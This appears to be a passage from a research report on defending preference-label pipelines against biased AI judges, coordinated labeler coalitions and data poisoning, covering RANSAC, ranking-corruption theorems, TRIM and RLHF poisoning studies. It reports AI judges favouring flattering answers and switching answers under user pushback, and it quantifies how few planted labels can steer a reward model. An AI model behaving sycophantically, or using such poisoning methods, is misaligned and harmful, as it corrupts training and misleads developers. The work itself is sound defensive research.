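Afzali and colleagues added labels favouring much longer answers to UltraFeedback until they made up 30% of the data, then fine-tuned a language model on it. Plain DPO produced answers averaging 407 tokens (word fragments). A variant called rDPO, which corrects for labels flipped at the same rate everywhere, averaged 450. The rDPO correction, designed for scattered errors, appears to have made this systematic error worse. GPT-4 still preferred the rDPO answers to those of any other method, possibly because it is also biased towards longer answers.

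Afzali and colleagues' method reduced the average to 363 tokens. In a separate test with harmful answers marked as preferred, it produced less harmful output than four alternatives. It first learns to imitate the bias from an extra dataset in which the bias is common, and then trains the final model away from it. Developers therefore have to know which bias to look for, which RANSAC does not require.

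### AI judges and shared tools

Labelers who consult the same AI model can inherit its errors. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. These figures concern writing, and the share may be lower for tasks that only require a click. Model suggestions built into the official labeling tool can have the same effect. In a 410-person experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them, which shifted the distribution of labels towards the model's.

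When AI models replace all the labelers, researchers can measure the correlation of errors directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of answers with trusted preference labels, and *SynthAVE* (2026) had models check product information for online shops. All three papers used the formula for effective numbers above, with the number of judges per item in place of b.

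| Study | Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Inference | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 | Preferences | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10, from five small open models | Preferences | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | Preferences | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | Product information | 0.36 | 2.6 |

On the inference task, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. On preferences, the panel's majority was right 92.7% of the time, while its best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

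Human labelers' errors seem less correlated, though they are still not independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the inference tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The true correlation could be higher, because Kohli drew labels at random from each item's overall results, which captures differences in difficulty between items but not the lasting habits of individual people.

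More accurate judges are not more independent. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested came from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

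Choosing judges from different families therefore only partly reduces the correlation. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a smaller difference, and in each of that study's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones.

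AI judges can also share a bias that people lack. On the rewritten answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, AI judges chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If such judges supplied the labels, a reward that favors flattery would win the vote on these pairs by a wide margin.

A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the trusted labels on 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where the judges most swayed by answer order already disagreed with the trusted label. After the reversal, the majority was wrong on almost all of these pairs, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This was probably because one group of judges was wrong exactly where the others were right, which offset the correlation within each group.

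## When labelers coordinate

A shared bias pushes labels towards whatever people happen to overrate, such as length or flattery. But a coalition of labelers can choose a false reward and agree in advance how to answer. The margin formula gives how large a coalition must be to win RANSAC's vote.

### The breaking point

As before, only the disputed pairs decide the vote. Coalition members supply a share q of these labels and always vote for the false reward. Honest labelers supply the rest, and a share 1 − ε of their labels agrees with the target reward. The target's share of the vote on these pairs is therefore

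(1 − q)(1 − ε)

and on average it wins only if this is more than one half. Solving for q, the coalition wins once its share passes

(1 − 2ε) / (2(1 − ε))

If honest labelers never err, the coalition needs half of the labels. Honest errors lower this threshold, because a mistake on a disputed pair supports the false reward. For example, if 38 of 100 labels on disputed pairs are planted and the honest error rate is 0.2, then on average 49.6 of the 62 honest labels support the target and 12.4 support the false reward. The planted labels bring the false reward's total to 50.4, a narrow majority.

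The table gives the threshold for other error rates. The second column shows the score gap at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that rate, and the last column applies when the two rewards disagree on only 1% of the pairs.

| Honest error rate ε | Score gap | Coalition's share of disputed labels | Share of the whole dataset, if 1% is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 0.50% |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 47% | 0.47% |
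| 0.1 | 2.2 | 44% | 0.44% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 37.5% | 0.38% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 29% | 0.29% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 17% | 0.17% |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 9% | 0.09% |

A coalition can most easily reverse near-ties, where it usually has the least to gain. To reverse a clear preference, it must supply almost half of the labels. These thresholds are averages, so a slightly smaller coalition sometimes succeeds by chance. With 500 disputed labels and ε = 0.2, a coalition that supplies 35% of them ties or wins about one time in ten.

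Labelers who click at random do far less damage than coordinated ones. On average, half of their labels agree with the target reward, so the target keeps its expected lead however many of them there are, as long as the honest labelers are right more than half the time.

Learning theory draws the same distinction. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the correct answer and the state of the learning algorithm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises later work showing that many algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when errors are random and affect less than half of the labels. When an adversary chooses the errors, the share of errors is essentially a lower limit on the error rate that any algorithm can guarantee. RANSAC can do worse than that limit, because a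 coalition that supplies 10% of a dataset and can choose which pairs it labels can outvote even perfect honest labelers on almost 20% of the pairs.

### Getting labels onto the right pairs

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 comparisons concerned drug doses. With ε = 0.2, 38 planted labels are enough to make the filter select a reward that is wrong about all 100 and right about everything else. Coalition members can answer the other 9,900 comparisons honestly, which also helps them pass quality checks.

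Coordinated labelers still have to get their labels onto the 100 drug-dose pairs. If developers assign comparisons at random, a coalition with 0.4% of the labelers will supply less than one of those labels on average. It needs about 38% of the workforce to supply 38. But if the vendor sends all medical questions to a team of ten specialists, four of them are enough. The same problem arises if labelers can choose their own tasks.

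The reward model must also be able to represent the false reward. A reward that is linear in accuracy and brevity cannot single out drug doses, so any false reward of that form also changes which answer is preferred in other pairs, and the coalition needs a majority of the labels across all the affected pairs combined. A more flexible reward model can represent narrower exceptions, which require fewer planted labels.

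### Whether RANSAC draws the false reward

RANSAC can select a false reward only if that reward is among the candidates it draws. Suppose RANSAC uses subsets of ten, and a coalition supplies 40% of all labels. If the coalition backs the exact reverse of the target ranking, every pair is disputed.

| | Honest labelers never err | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels supporting the target | 60% | 48% |
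| Labels supporting the reverse | 40% | 52% |
| Chance that all ten labels support the target | 1 in 165 | 1 in 1,540 |
| Chance that all ten labels support the reverse | 1 in 9,540 | 1 in 690 |

If honest labelers never err, 760 draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean subset and only about an 8% chance of one made up entirely of planted labels. If honest labelers err 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), their mistakes also support the reverse ranking, so RANSAC draws subsets that fully support it more than twice as often as subsets that fully support the target. A 99% chance of a clean subset then requires about 7,100 draws, of which about ten will fully support the reverse ranking.

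Random sampling adds no real protection when labelers coordinate, because the ranking with more labels behind it is more likely to come up in the random draw and also wins the vote.

A narrow false reward is even easier to draw. Suppose again that 1% of the pairs are disputed, that the coalition supplies 40% of the labels on them, and that ε is 0.2 everywhere. Most labels in a subset then support both rewards. The chance that all ten labels support the false reward, with at least one on a disputed pair, is 1 in 152. For the target reward it is 1 in 165. About 700 draws give a 99% chance of finding the false reward, compared with 3,200 for the exact reverse. (This calculation assumes that ten such labels are enough to determine a reward, which is optimistic for yes/no labels.)

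### Corrupting a single cut

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for when planted comparisons can hide the true scores. It assumes that honest comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each compared pair has a win rate, the share of its comparisons that one item won. The adversary knows the true scores and all the honest data, and can add, delete or change the win rates of some pairs. The theorem also assumes that the honest win rates are exact, as they would be with unlimited labels per pair.

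A cut divides the items into two groups, and a compared pair crosses the cut if it has one item in each group. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the data determine the true scores if and only if, for every cut, more uncorrupted pairs than corrupted pairs cross it.

A five-item example illustrates the danger. Each item has a positive weight, and its chance of beating another item is its weight divided by the sum of both weights. A Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of such a weight. The true weights are 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, so item 5 is the best and item 1 the worst. An adversary who wants to promote items 1 and 2 changes only the three pairs that link them to the rest.

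| Pair | True chance that the first item wins | After corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/3 | 7/11 |
| 2 and 4 | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 4 and 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

All seven win rates now fit the weights 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 exactly. Item 2 ranks first, item 1 second, and item 5 has dropped to third.

Checking for contradictions does not expose the corruption. It raises the scores of items 1 and 2 by about 1.25 relative to the other three and leaves the differences within each group unchanged. On the loop from item 1 to item 3 to item 4 and back to item 1, the extra 1.25 is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The same happens on every other loop, because a loop that leaves a group has to return to it.

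In a RANSAC vote with one vote per pair, the false scores get all seven votes and the true scores get four. If the adversary left one of the three pairs unchanged, the false scores would still win by six votes to five.

The proof of the theorem resembles the argument about disputed pairs. Suppose two different sets of scores are both candidates. Put two items in the same class if both candidates give the same score difference between them. A pair within a class then fits both candidates or neither, while a pair that links two classes can fit only one. Take the cut between any one class and all the other items. If most of the pairs that cross it are uncorrupted, they fit the true scores, so the false scores cannot have a majority there. Conversely, if corrupted pairs make up at least half of some cut, the adversary can shift the scores on one side, as in the example, and nobody can tell which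 of the crossing pairs are uncorrupted.

This also settles when RANSAC's count picks the right winner in this setting. Adding up the cuts around all the classes counts every disputed pair twice. If uncorrupted pairs have a majority in each of these cuts, they have a majority among the disputed pairs as a whole. The true scores then get more votes than any rival, and RANSAC will select them if it draws a clean spanning tree. (This step is a deduction from the theorem, which does not itself mention RANSAC.)

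Rankings are easiest to corrupt at the smallest cuts, where the fewest comparisons link one group of outputs to the rest. For example, labelers might split 100 outputs into two groups of 50, then compare every pair within each group and each output with one partner in the other group. Only 50 of the 2,500 compared pairs would link the groups. An adversary who corrupts 26 of those 50, about 1% of the data, can move one whole group above the other, even though no output has more than one corrupted comparison among its 50.

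Agarwal and colleagues found such weak points in two real datasets from earlier ranking research, which contain cuts where corrupting a single pair destroys the majority. Preference datasets with one pair of outputs per prompt are an extreme case. If each output has its own free score, whoever controls a pair's labels decides its order. A reward based on shared features can use evidence from other prompts, but only if those prompts involve the same features.

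### The one-quarter threshold and the loop filter

Small cuts are rare if developers choose the pairs at random and collect enough of them. For such random comparison graphs, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true scores remain identifiable if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's comparisons. Above a quarter, some corruptions make the scores unidentifiable.

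The one-quarter threshold comes from the most efficient attack, which splits the outputs into two halves. If each output has 40 comparisons, about 20 of them are with outputs in the other half. Corrupting 11 of those 20 gives the adversary a majority of the comparisons between the halves while affecting only 27.5% of each output's comparisons. An uneven split does not help the adversary, because outputs in the smaller group have at least about half of their comparisons with the larger group. An adversary who can corrupt less than a quarter of each output's comparisons therefore cannot corrupt half of the comparisons between the groups.

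This suggests a stricter test than counting total votes. If corruption is below a quarter, the true scores fit more than three quarters of every item's comparisons, and no false scores do. RANSAC could check that a candidate passes this threshold for each item before accepting it as the winner. A bare majority is not enough, because a false ranking can come close to three quarters. The test also relies on developers knowing that corruption is below a quarter.

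Trying every possible set of scores is impractical, so Agarwal and colleagues propose a filter based on loops. In consistent data, the score differences around a loop sum to zero. A loop that fails this test must contain at least one corrupted pair. The filter works as follows:

1. Find all short loops that are inconsistent.
2. Give each pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1, keeping the total as low as possible. The values in each inconsistent loop must add up to at least 1, and the total around any one item must stay below a limit.
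3. Delete the pairs whose suspicion exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the scores from the remaining pairs with a standard ranking method.

Unlike RANSAC, the filter does not need to draw a clean spanning tree, so it avoids the exponential number of draws.

Its proven tolerance is much lower than a quarter. With n items and an average of D comparisons per item, the proof allows at most a fraction log D / (125 log n) of each item's comparisons to be corrupted. Even if labelers compare every pair, this is only about 0.8%, so an item would need at least 125 comparisons before the guarantee covered a single corrupted one.

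The filter did much better in experiments. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50 items and corrupted between 5% and 25% of the comparisons of the items they promoted, concentrating the corruption on one cut. The filter's error stayed level until the corruption became heavy, while the error of two standard methods rose steadily. Results were similar when they added corrupted comparisons to two real datasets. But the simulation with sampled labels had roughly 1,600 labels per pair, while Nvidia's collection has three to five. With so few labels, honest win rates vary so much that many honest loops look inconsistent.

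The filter also needs each measurement to belong to at least one loop whose other measurements are all clean. *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (2019) studies a more general version of the problem and shows that such a loop determines exactly how corrupt the remaining measurement is. The five-item example fails this condition because every loop through a changed pair contains another changed pair.

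Scattered errors rarely escape detection this way. In simulations reported in *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014), two outlier detectors identified randomly reversed comparisons almost perfectly when the reversals were sparse and the data plentiful. Their performance fell to chance only when half of the comparisons were reversed.

### The limit at half of the labelers

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) counts corrupt voters instead of corrupt pairs. It calls these voters "Byzantine", a computer science term for participants who may behave in any way, including lying and colluding. In this paper, they also know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm. The paper proves that a method that removes suspicious voters can approximately recover the scores if fewer than half of the voters are Byzantine. It also proves that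 no algorithm can do so reliably for every possible set of scores if half or more are Byzantine.

The impossibility proof swaps the roles of the honest and coordinated labelers. Suppose there are 100 labelers and two groups of outputs, X and Y. In one scenario, X is better, labelers 1 to 50 are honest, and labelers 51 to 100 vote exactly as honest people would if Y were better, including occasional mistakes. In the other, Y is better, labelers 51 to 100 are honest, and labelers 1 to 50 vote as if X were better. Because both scenarios produce data with the same distribution, an algorithm that identified the better group more than half of the time in each would have to name X and Y each with a probability above one half, which is impossible. More labels per person or more computing power would not help.

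The threshold is one half for Datar and colleagues' algorithm and one quarter in the model of Agarwal and colleagues because the two adversaries have different powers. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the adversary chooses which pairs to corrupt. A quarter of all pairs is enough because the adversary can concentrate them on a cut that contains half of the pairs, where they form a majority. Datar and colleagues' algorithm assigns voters to pairs before anyone votes, so a coalition with 30% of the voters has about 30% of the votes on every pair and cannot concentrate them on one cut. In both models, the adversary must control about half of the evidence that separates the true scores from the false ones.

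Datar and colleagues also object that the earlier model treats each pair as either wholly compromised or wholly clean, whereas in practice honest and dishonest people may judge the same pair. With five randomly assigned labels per pair, a coalition of 6% of labelers would label at least one in 27% of the pairs, already above the one-quarter limit. But counting all those pairs as corrupt exaggerates the coalition's power, because controlling one label out of five doesn't let it set a pair's win rate freely.

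RANSAC's own breaking point of 37.5% at ε = 0.2 is below one half for another reason: it counts labels without considering who gave them. Suppose each labeler judges 20 disputed pairs and the coalition makes up 40% of the labelers. The target reward gets 48% of the labels and loses. But an honest labeler with an error rate of 20% sides with the target on most of those 20 pairs 99.7% of the time. If each person had one vote, decided by the majority of their own labels, the target would get almost 60% of the votes. (This is a simplified calculation, not the method of Datar and colleagues.)

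Research on data from untrusted sources shows how much it helps to know who supplied each observation. The task is to estimate a probability distribution, such as the share of people who prefer A to B, from batches of n observations each, when an adversary supplies a share β of the batches. According to *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019), no method can guarantee an error below β/√(2n), even if all honest batches follow the same distribution. With β = 0.4, this limit is 0.2 for batches of two and 0.04 for batches of 50. The paper's algorithm comes close to the limit for any β below one half. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) proves that the limit remains even with infinitely many batches, again by constructing two possible true distributions that produce identical data. A coalition therefore loses influence when each person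 supplies more labels, but hiring more people does not weaken it if its share of the labelers stays the same.

A coalition could try to blend in by making mistakes at the honest rate. In the example with ε = 0.2 and a coalition of 40% of the labelers, its members would then vote against the target reward 20% of the time. The target would get 44% of all labels and lose. Unanimous voting gives the target the most votes the coalition can provide, but it also makes the members easiest to distinguish from honest labelers.

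*Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (Suh, Tan and Zhao, 2016) analyses this kind of imitation. Honest labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and adversaries prefer the worse item as often as honest labelers prefer the better one. If η is the honest share, the number of labels needed to find the best K items grows in proportion to 1/(2η − 1)². Compared with a fully honest crowd, a crowd that is 75% honest needs four times as many labels, and one that is 60% honest needs 25 times as many. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the ranking. If the developers do not know η, the paper's method needs still more labels, with a proven requirement that grows in proportion to 1/(2η − 1)⁴.

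Datar and colleagues' guarantee also requires many votes. With 100 items and a 40% coalition, the faster version of their method needs more than 4,000 votes per pair under the conditions of the proof. The threshold of one half is therefore achievable in principle, but only with a great deal of data.

### Why RANSAC resists adversaries in subspace recovery

*RANSAC Revisited* (Chen, Ma and Fattahi, 2025) credits RANSAC with "strong robustness to adversarial outliers". The paper studies subspace recovery, in which most data points lie on or near a low-dimensional flat surface in a high-dimensional space. An adversary inspects the points and replaces some of them with arbitrary others.

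In one test with 500 points, the clean points lay on a 10-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. The outliers were coordinated, since they all lay on a single two-dimensional plane at right angles to that subspace. Most of the existing methods tested failed quickly as the share of outliers grew, but RANSAC remained comparatively stable.

The true subspace wins the vote because it contains more points. If 100 of the 500 points are outliers, it contains the other 400. A rival 10-dimensional subspace can contain all 100 outliers, since they lie in a plane, but that leaves only eight more dimensions. In general it can then include only eight clean points, for a total of 108.

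*Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers* (Maunu and Lerman, 2019) identifies the condition behind this. The clean points must be in general position, meaning that any d of them determine the full d-dimensional subspace. Any rival subspace can then contain at most d − 1 clean points. With 500 points and d = 10, the true subspace contains more points than any rival as long as there are at most 245 outliers, or 49% of the data. In the worst case, where all 245 outliers lie on one line, the true subspace contains 255 points and the best rival contains 254.

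Chen and colleagues make related assumptions. They draw the clean points from a continuous distribution, which puts them in general position, and require most of them to extend a meaningful distance in every direction of the subspace. Almost no clean point then fits a rival subspace that differs substantially from the true one. For preference labels, this would mean that a false reward ranks nearly every pair differently from the target, so honest labels could not help the coalition.

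Maunu and Lerman also show that, without general position, every rival must be contradicted by more clean points than there are outliers. In one of their examples, the clean points lie in equal numbers on d axes. With 1,000 clean points on ten axes, 100 outliers at a single new point are enough for a tie, because a rival can include the outliers in place of one axis. In another example, all but one of the axes have a single clean point each. Two outliers are then enough for a rival to win, however many clean points lie on the remaining axis.

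Preference data often look more like these examples. If only 100 comparisons involve drug doses, only those can contradict a reward that is wrong about drug doses alone. When comparisons are graded and each item has its own free score, the fewest clean comparisons that can contradict a rival are those across the smallest cut, which is the split of the items into two groups with the fewest clean comparisons between them. Maunu and Lerman's condition then means that the total number of planted comparisons is smaller than the number of clean ones across that cut. This is a cautious version of the rule Agarwal and colleagues prove.

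Comparisons could meet the stronger condition if labelers gave exact grades and the reward were linear in features that vary on every pair. For example, the earlier target reward weights accuracy at 1 and brevity at 0.6, while a rival might weight both at 1. If one output is 2 points more accurate and 1 point less brief than another, the target predicts a lead of 1.4 and the rival predicts a lead of 1. An exact grade of 1.4 would rule out the rival, but a yes/no label or a grade rounded to the nearest whole number would fit both rewards.

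Exact grades would also keep honest errors from helping the coalition, because a mistaken grade would rarely match the one the false reward predicts. The false reward would then get only the coalition's votes, and the breaking point would rise to (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). Here ε is the share of honest grades that miss the target's prediction by more than the tolerance. The breaking point would rise from 37.5% to 44% at ε = 0.2, and from 17% to 37.5% at ε = 0.4.

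Noise limits this advantage. Chen and colleagues found that RANSAC performed considerably worse when they added random noise to the points. Noisy human grades would require a tolerance so wide that many honest grades could also count as votes for a rival close to the target.

RANSAC also failed badly when Chen and colleagues set the dimension one too high. The clean points span only 10 dimensions, so any subset that spans 11 must contain an outlier. A reward with unnecessary features creates a similar risk, because planted labels can determine the weights that clean labels do not determine.

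The number of draws needed to find a clean subset also still grows exponentially with the dimension, d. With 255 clean points out of 500, RANSAC needs about 840 draws on average for ten dimensions and 5 × 10¹¹ for 40. Maunu and Lerman show that the number stays small in high dimensions if clean points outnumber outliers by a factor of about d. For a reward with 100 features, that would allow only about 1% of the labels to be wrong, including honest mistakes.

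## What experiments with planted labels show

The breaking points for coalitions come from calculation and ranking theory, while experiments show how much damage planted data does in practice and how much of that data filters catch. For RANSAC, the most direct evidence comes from linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

### RANSAC against planted regression data

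In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) took 1,400 records from each of three datasets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They added planted points until these made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. At 20%, one common type of linear model changed its predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients.

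They then compared RANSAC with other defences. Huber regression limits the influence of points with large errors. RONI rejects points that worsen a model's predictions on a small validation sample. Their own method, TRIM, works in four steps:

1. Fit a model to a random subset as large as the number of clean points.
2. Compute the model's error on every point in the dataset.
3. Keep the points with the smallest errors, again as many as there are clean points.
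4. Fit the model to those points, and repeat from step 2 until the selection stops changing.

The table shows the mean squared error for house prices with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. (The Huber and RONI figures combine two ratios from the paper.)

| Defence | Error compared with a model trained on clean data |
|---|---|
| None | 60 times as high |
| Huber regression | 198 times as high |
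| RONI | 71 times as high |
| RANSAC | 4.7 times as high |
| TRIM | within 1% |

RANSAC removed most of the damage in this case, but its error was still almost five times the clean model's. In another case, its error was 75 times TRIM's. On all three datasets, TRIM's error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's.

Jagielski and colleagues explain that the older methods look for outliers, whereas the planted points resembled the clean data. In RANSAC, a planted point just inside the tolerance counts as much as any other inlier and is then included in the final fit. TRIM has no fixed tolerance and always removes the points that fit worst.

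The number of features probably hurt RANSAC too. The house data had 275, so a minimal subset would contain about 276 points. With 20% planted points, the chance that all 276 are clean is below 1 in 10²⁶. Jagielski and colleagues instead tried five subset sizes, starting at 25 points, and reported the best result. Even a random subset of 25 is entirely clean only 0.4% of the time. Their version also accepted the first model with fewer outliers than planted points, rather than looking for the model with the most votes.

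These results apply only partly to preference data. In the regression tests, an attacker could choose both the features and the value of each planted point, while a labeler can only pick one of two given outputs. The tests also measured overall error, not whether a particular false model won. But planted points that look normal are an even greater problem with binary labels, because a dishonest answer has the same form as an honest one.

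### Later findings about TRIM

TRIM resembles the fit-and-delete procedure that Fischler and Bolles warned against, except that a point TRIM has dropped can return in a later round. TRIM also requires the number of points to drop as an input, and Jagielski and colleagues gave it the correct number.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested what happens when TRIM is given the wrong share of planted points. They planted 4% and set TRIM's assumed share to values between zero and 10%. The error rose when the share was set too low, because planted points stayed in the data, and when it was set too high, because TRIM removed useful clean points. They propose a version of TRIM that searches for the right share.

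Their warfarin example also shows that an attacker may need little access. Each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied 1.7% of the data on average, so one of them could plausibly plant 2%. Adding that amount raised the median error of seven models by 29% and reduced the share of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by about a fifth. The error of Huber regression rose by less than 1%, although the method had done worse than no defence in the house-price test. A defence that works against one set of planted points may therefore fail against another.

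TRIM's mathematical guarantee also has a gap. For ordinary least squares with up to 20% planted points, Jagielski and colleagues prove that the best possible selection keeps the error within 1.25 times that of a clean model. But the bound leaves out as many clean points as there are planted ones, so TRIM could get a whole small group wrong without breaking the guarantee.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) demonstrates this weakness in a constructed example with three groups of 20 points. The attack aimed 30 planted points at one group, where they outnumbered the clean ones. The model therefore fit the planted points, and TRIM discarded clean points instead. As in a RANSAC vote, the planted points' majority within that group mattered more than their share of the whole dataset.

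Tests on photographs of faces gave mixed results, even though the researchers gave TRIM the exact number of planted photographs. In the best case, TRIM eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy for the targeted group. For another group, the loss grew from 24 to 26 points. When the researchers trained a larger model without any defence, planting about 38 photographs per group in a training set of 7,000 lowered accuracy by an average of 38.5 points for five groups and by only 2.9 points for everyone else.

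The same paper tested two filters designed to find hidden triggers, which are patterns that set off a planted behaviour. For one group of faces, the first filter removed 25.7% of the training data, including every planted photograph, but the group's accuracy loss shrank only from 22 to 19 points. The second found 45% of the planted photographs, but the loss grew to 29 points, so catching planted data does not guarantee a better model.

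*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, by Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), proposes Proda, an alternative to TRIM that is closer to RANSAC. They point out that TRIM's running time could grow exponentially in the worst case, although TRIM took only 0.02 seconds on the house prices. Proda fits models to many random subsets, selects the points closest to each model, and fits again. It keeps the selection with the lowest error, whereas RANSAC would count votes.

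Proda uses the same formula as RANSAC for the number of draws. With 20% planted points, subsets of 50 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the formula gives about 800,000 draws. This was feasible because the tests used only three to eight features. Proda did worse than TRIM with small subsets on three of four datasets, but about as well with larger subsets. This supports the earlier point that even a clean minimal subset can give a poor model.

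However, Wen and colleagues measured the error on the points each method kept. Any filter can lower this error by discarding points that are hard to predict, and both methods scored better than the clean data.

### Random swaps in preference labels

Random errors in preference labels do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs whose labels were left unchanged.

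With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model still got more than 61% of the pairs right with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only at 50%. The average score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer shrank at much lower swap rates, halving at 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this difference between accuracy and score gaps. In the model, randomly swapping 23.5% of the labels halves a score gap of 1, and swapping 15% halves a gap of 3, but the preferred output keeps the higher score until half of the labels are swapped. For the same reason, random swaps should rarely change the winner of RANSAC's vote if enough pairs are in dispute.

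Some changes don't show up in overall accuracy. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the clean model on 11% of the test pairs. With 30% swapped, it disagreed on 20%, and the correlation between an answer's score and its length had risen from 0.16 to 0.29.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the clean reward model. A model trained with half of its labels swapped did no better than a random choice. Yet the scores it gave its own picks kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

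Which labels were swapped also mattered. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, the smaller model reversed its answer on 40% of the test pairs. Swapping the 30% on the clearest pairs reversed 23%. A coalition also needs the fewest labels to win RANSAC's vote on close pairs. But changing labels on clear pairs can also do harm. In the robot tests of Bukharin and colleagues, flipping the quarter of labels with the largest gaps ruined ordinary training.

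Statistical tests could detect the random swaps. One test, which compared several trained models, detected them when 10% of the labels were swapped. Another needed only one model but missed some cases where fewer than 20% were swapped. Wu notes that these tests require either several models or a reference known to be clean, which developers usually lack. The tests also show only that a dataset has a problem, so developers would still have to find the bad labels.

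### Swapped choices that labelers do not notice

Planted labels can come from dishonest labelers, but someone with access to the records, or a software fault, could also change honest answers afterwards. Wu tested whether labelers would notice such a change, using a method from psychology for studying "choice blindness", people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, they were asked on the next page to justify the answer they had rejected, which was described as their choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Many gave reasons based on the answer they had rejected.

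Because the page showed only one answer and people had to rely on memory, the experiment doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong. It suggests that asking labelers to explain a recorded choice is a poor way to find altered labels. A better check would be to have them compare the same two answers again without seeing the earlier result.

AI judges behaved differently. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine of them accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could often find their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When one model's first reply contained only its choice, without reasoning, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

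Open disagreement was far more effective. When the user said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched to that answer 91% of the time. All 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges may be more or less resistant.

Large numbers of wrong labels have also gone unnoticed in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The bug was accidental, but a deliberate change to the same records could have had the same effect.

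### Chosen changes in preference labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed a selected 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, to make a 7-billion-parameter language model give longer answers. On 73% of prompts, the resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on the original labels. When they chose the 5% less selectively, the figure was 57%.

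The selective changes would have been hard to spot from the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones, which fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The less selective changes hardly affected that accuracy either, but they raised the final language model's share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%. The selective changes raised it to 9.9%.

Another early paper, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), assumed an attacker who could add new comparisons to existing preference data, which an ordinary labeler cannot do. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study by a different Wu and colleagues in which changing 0.3% of the labels manipulated a reward model and got past conventional defences. Researchers have since proposed more specific defences, for instance in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

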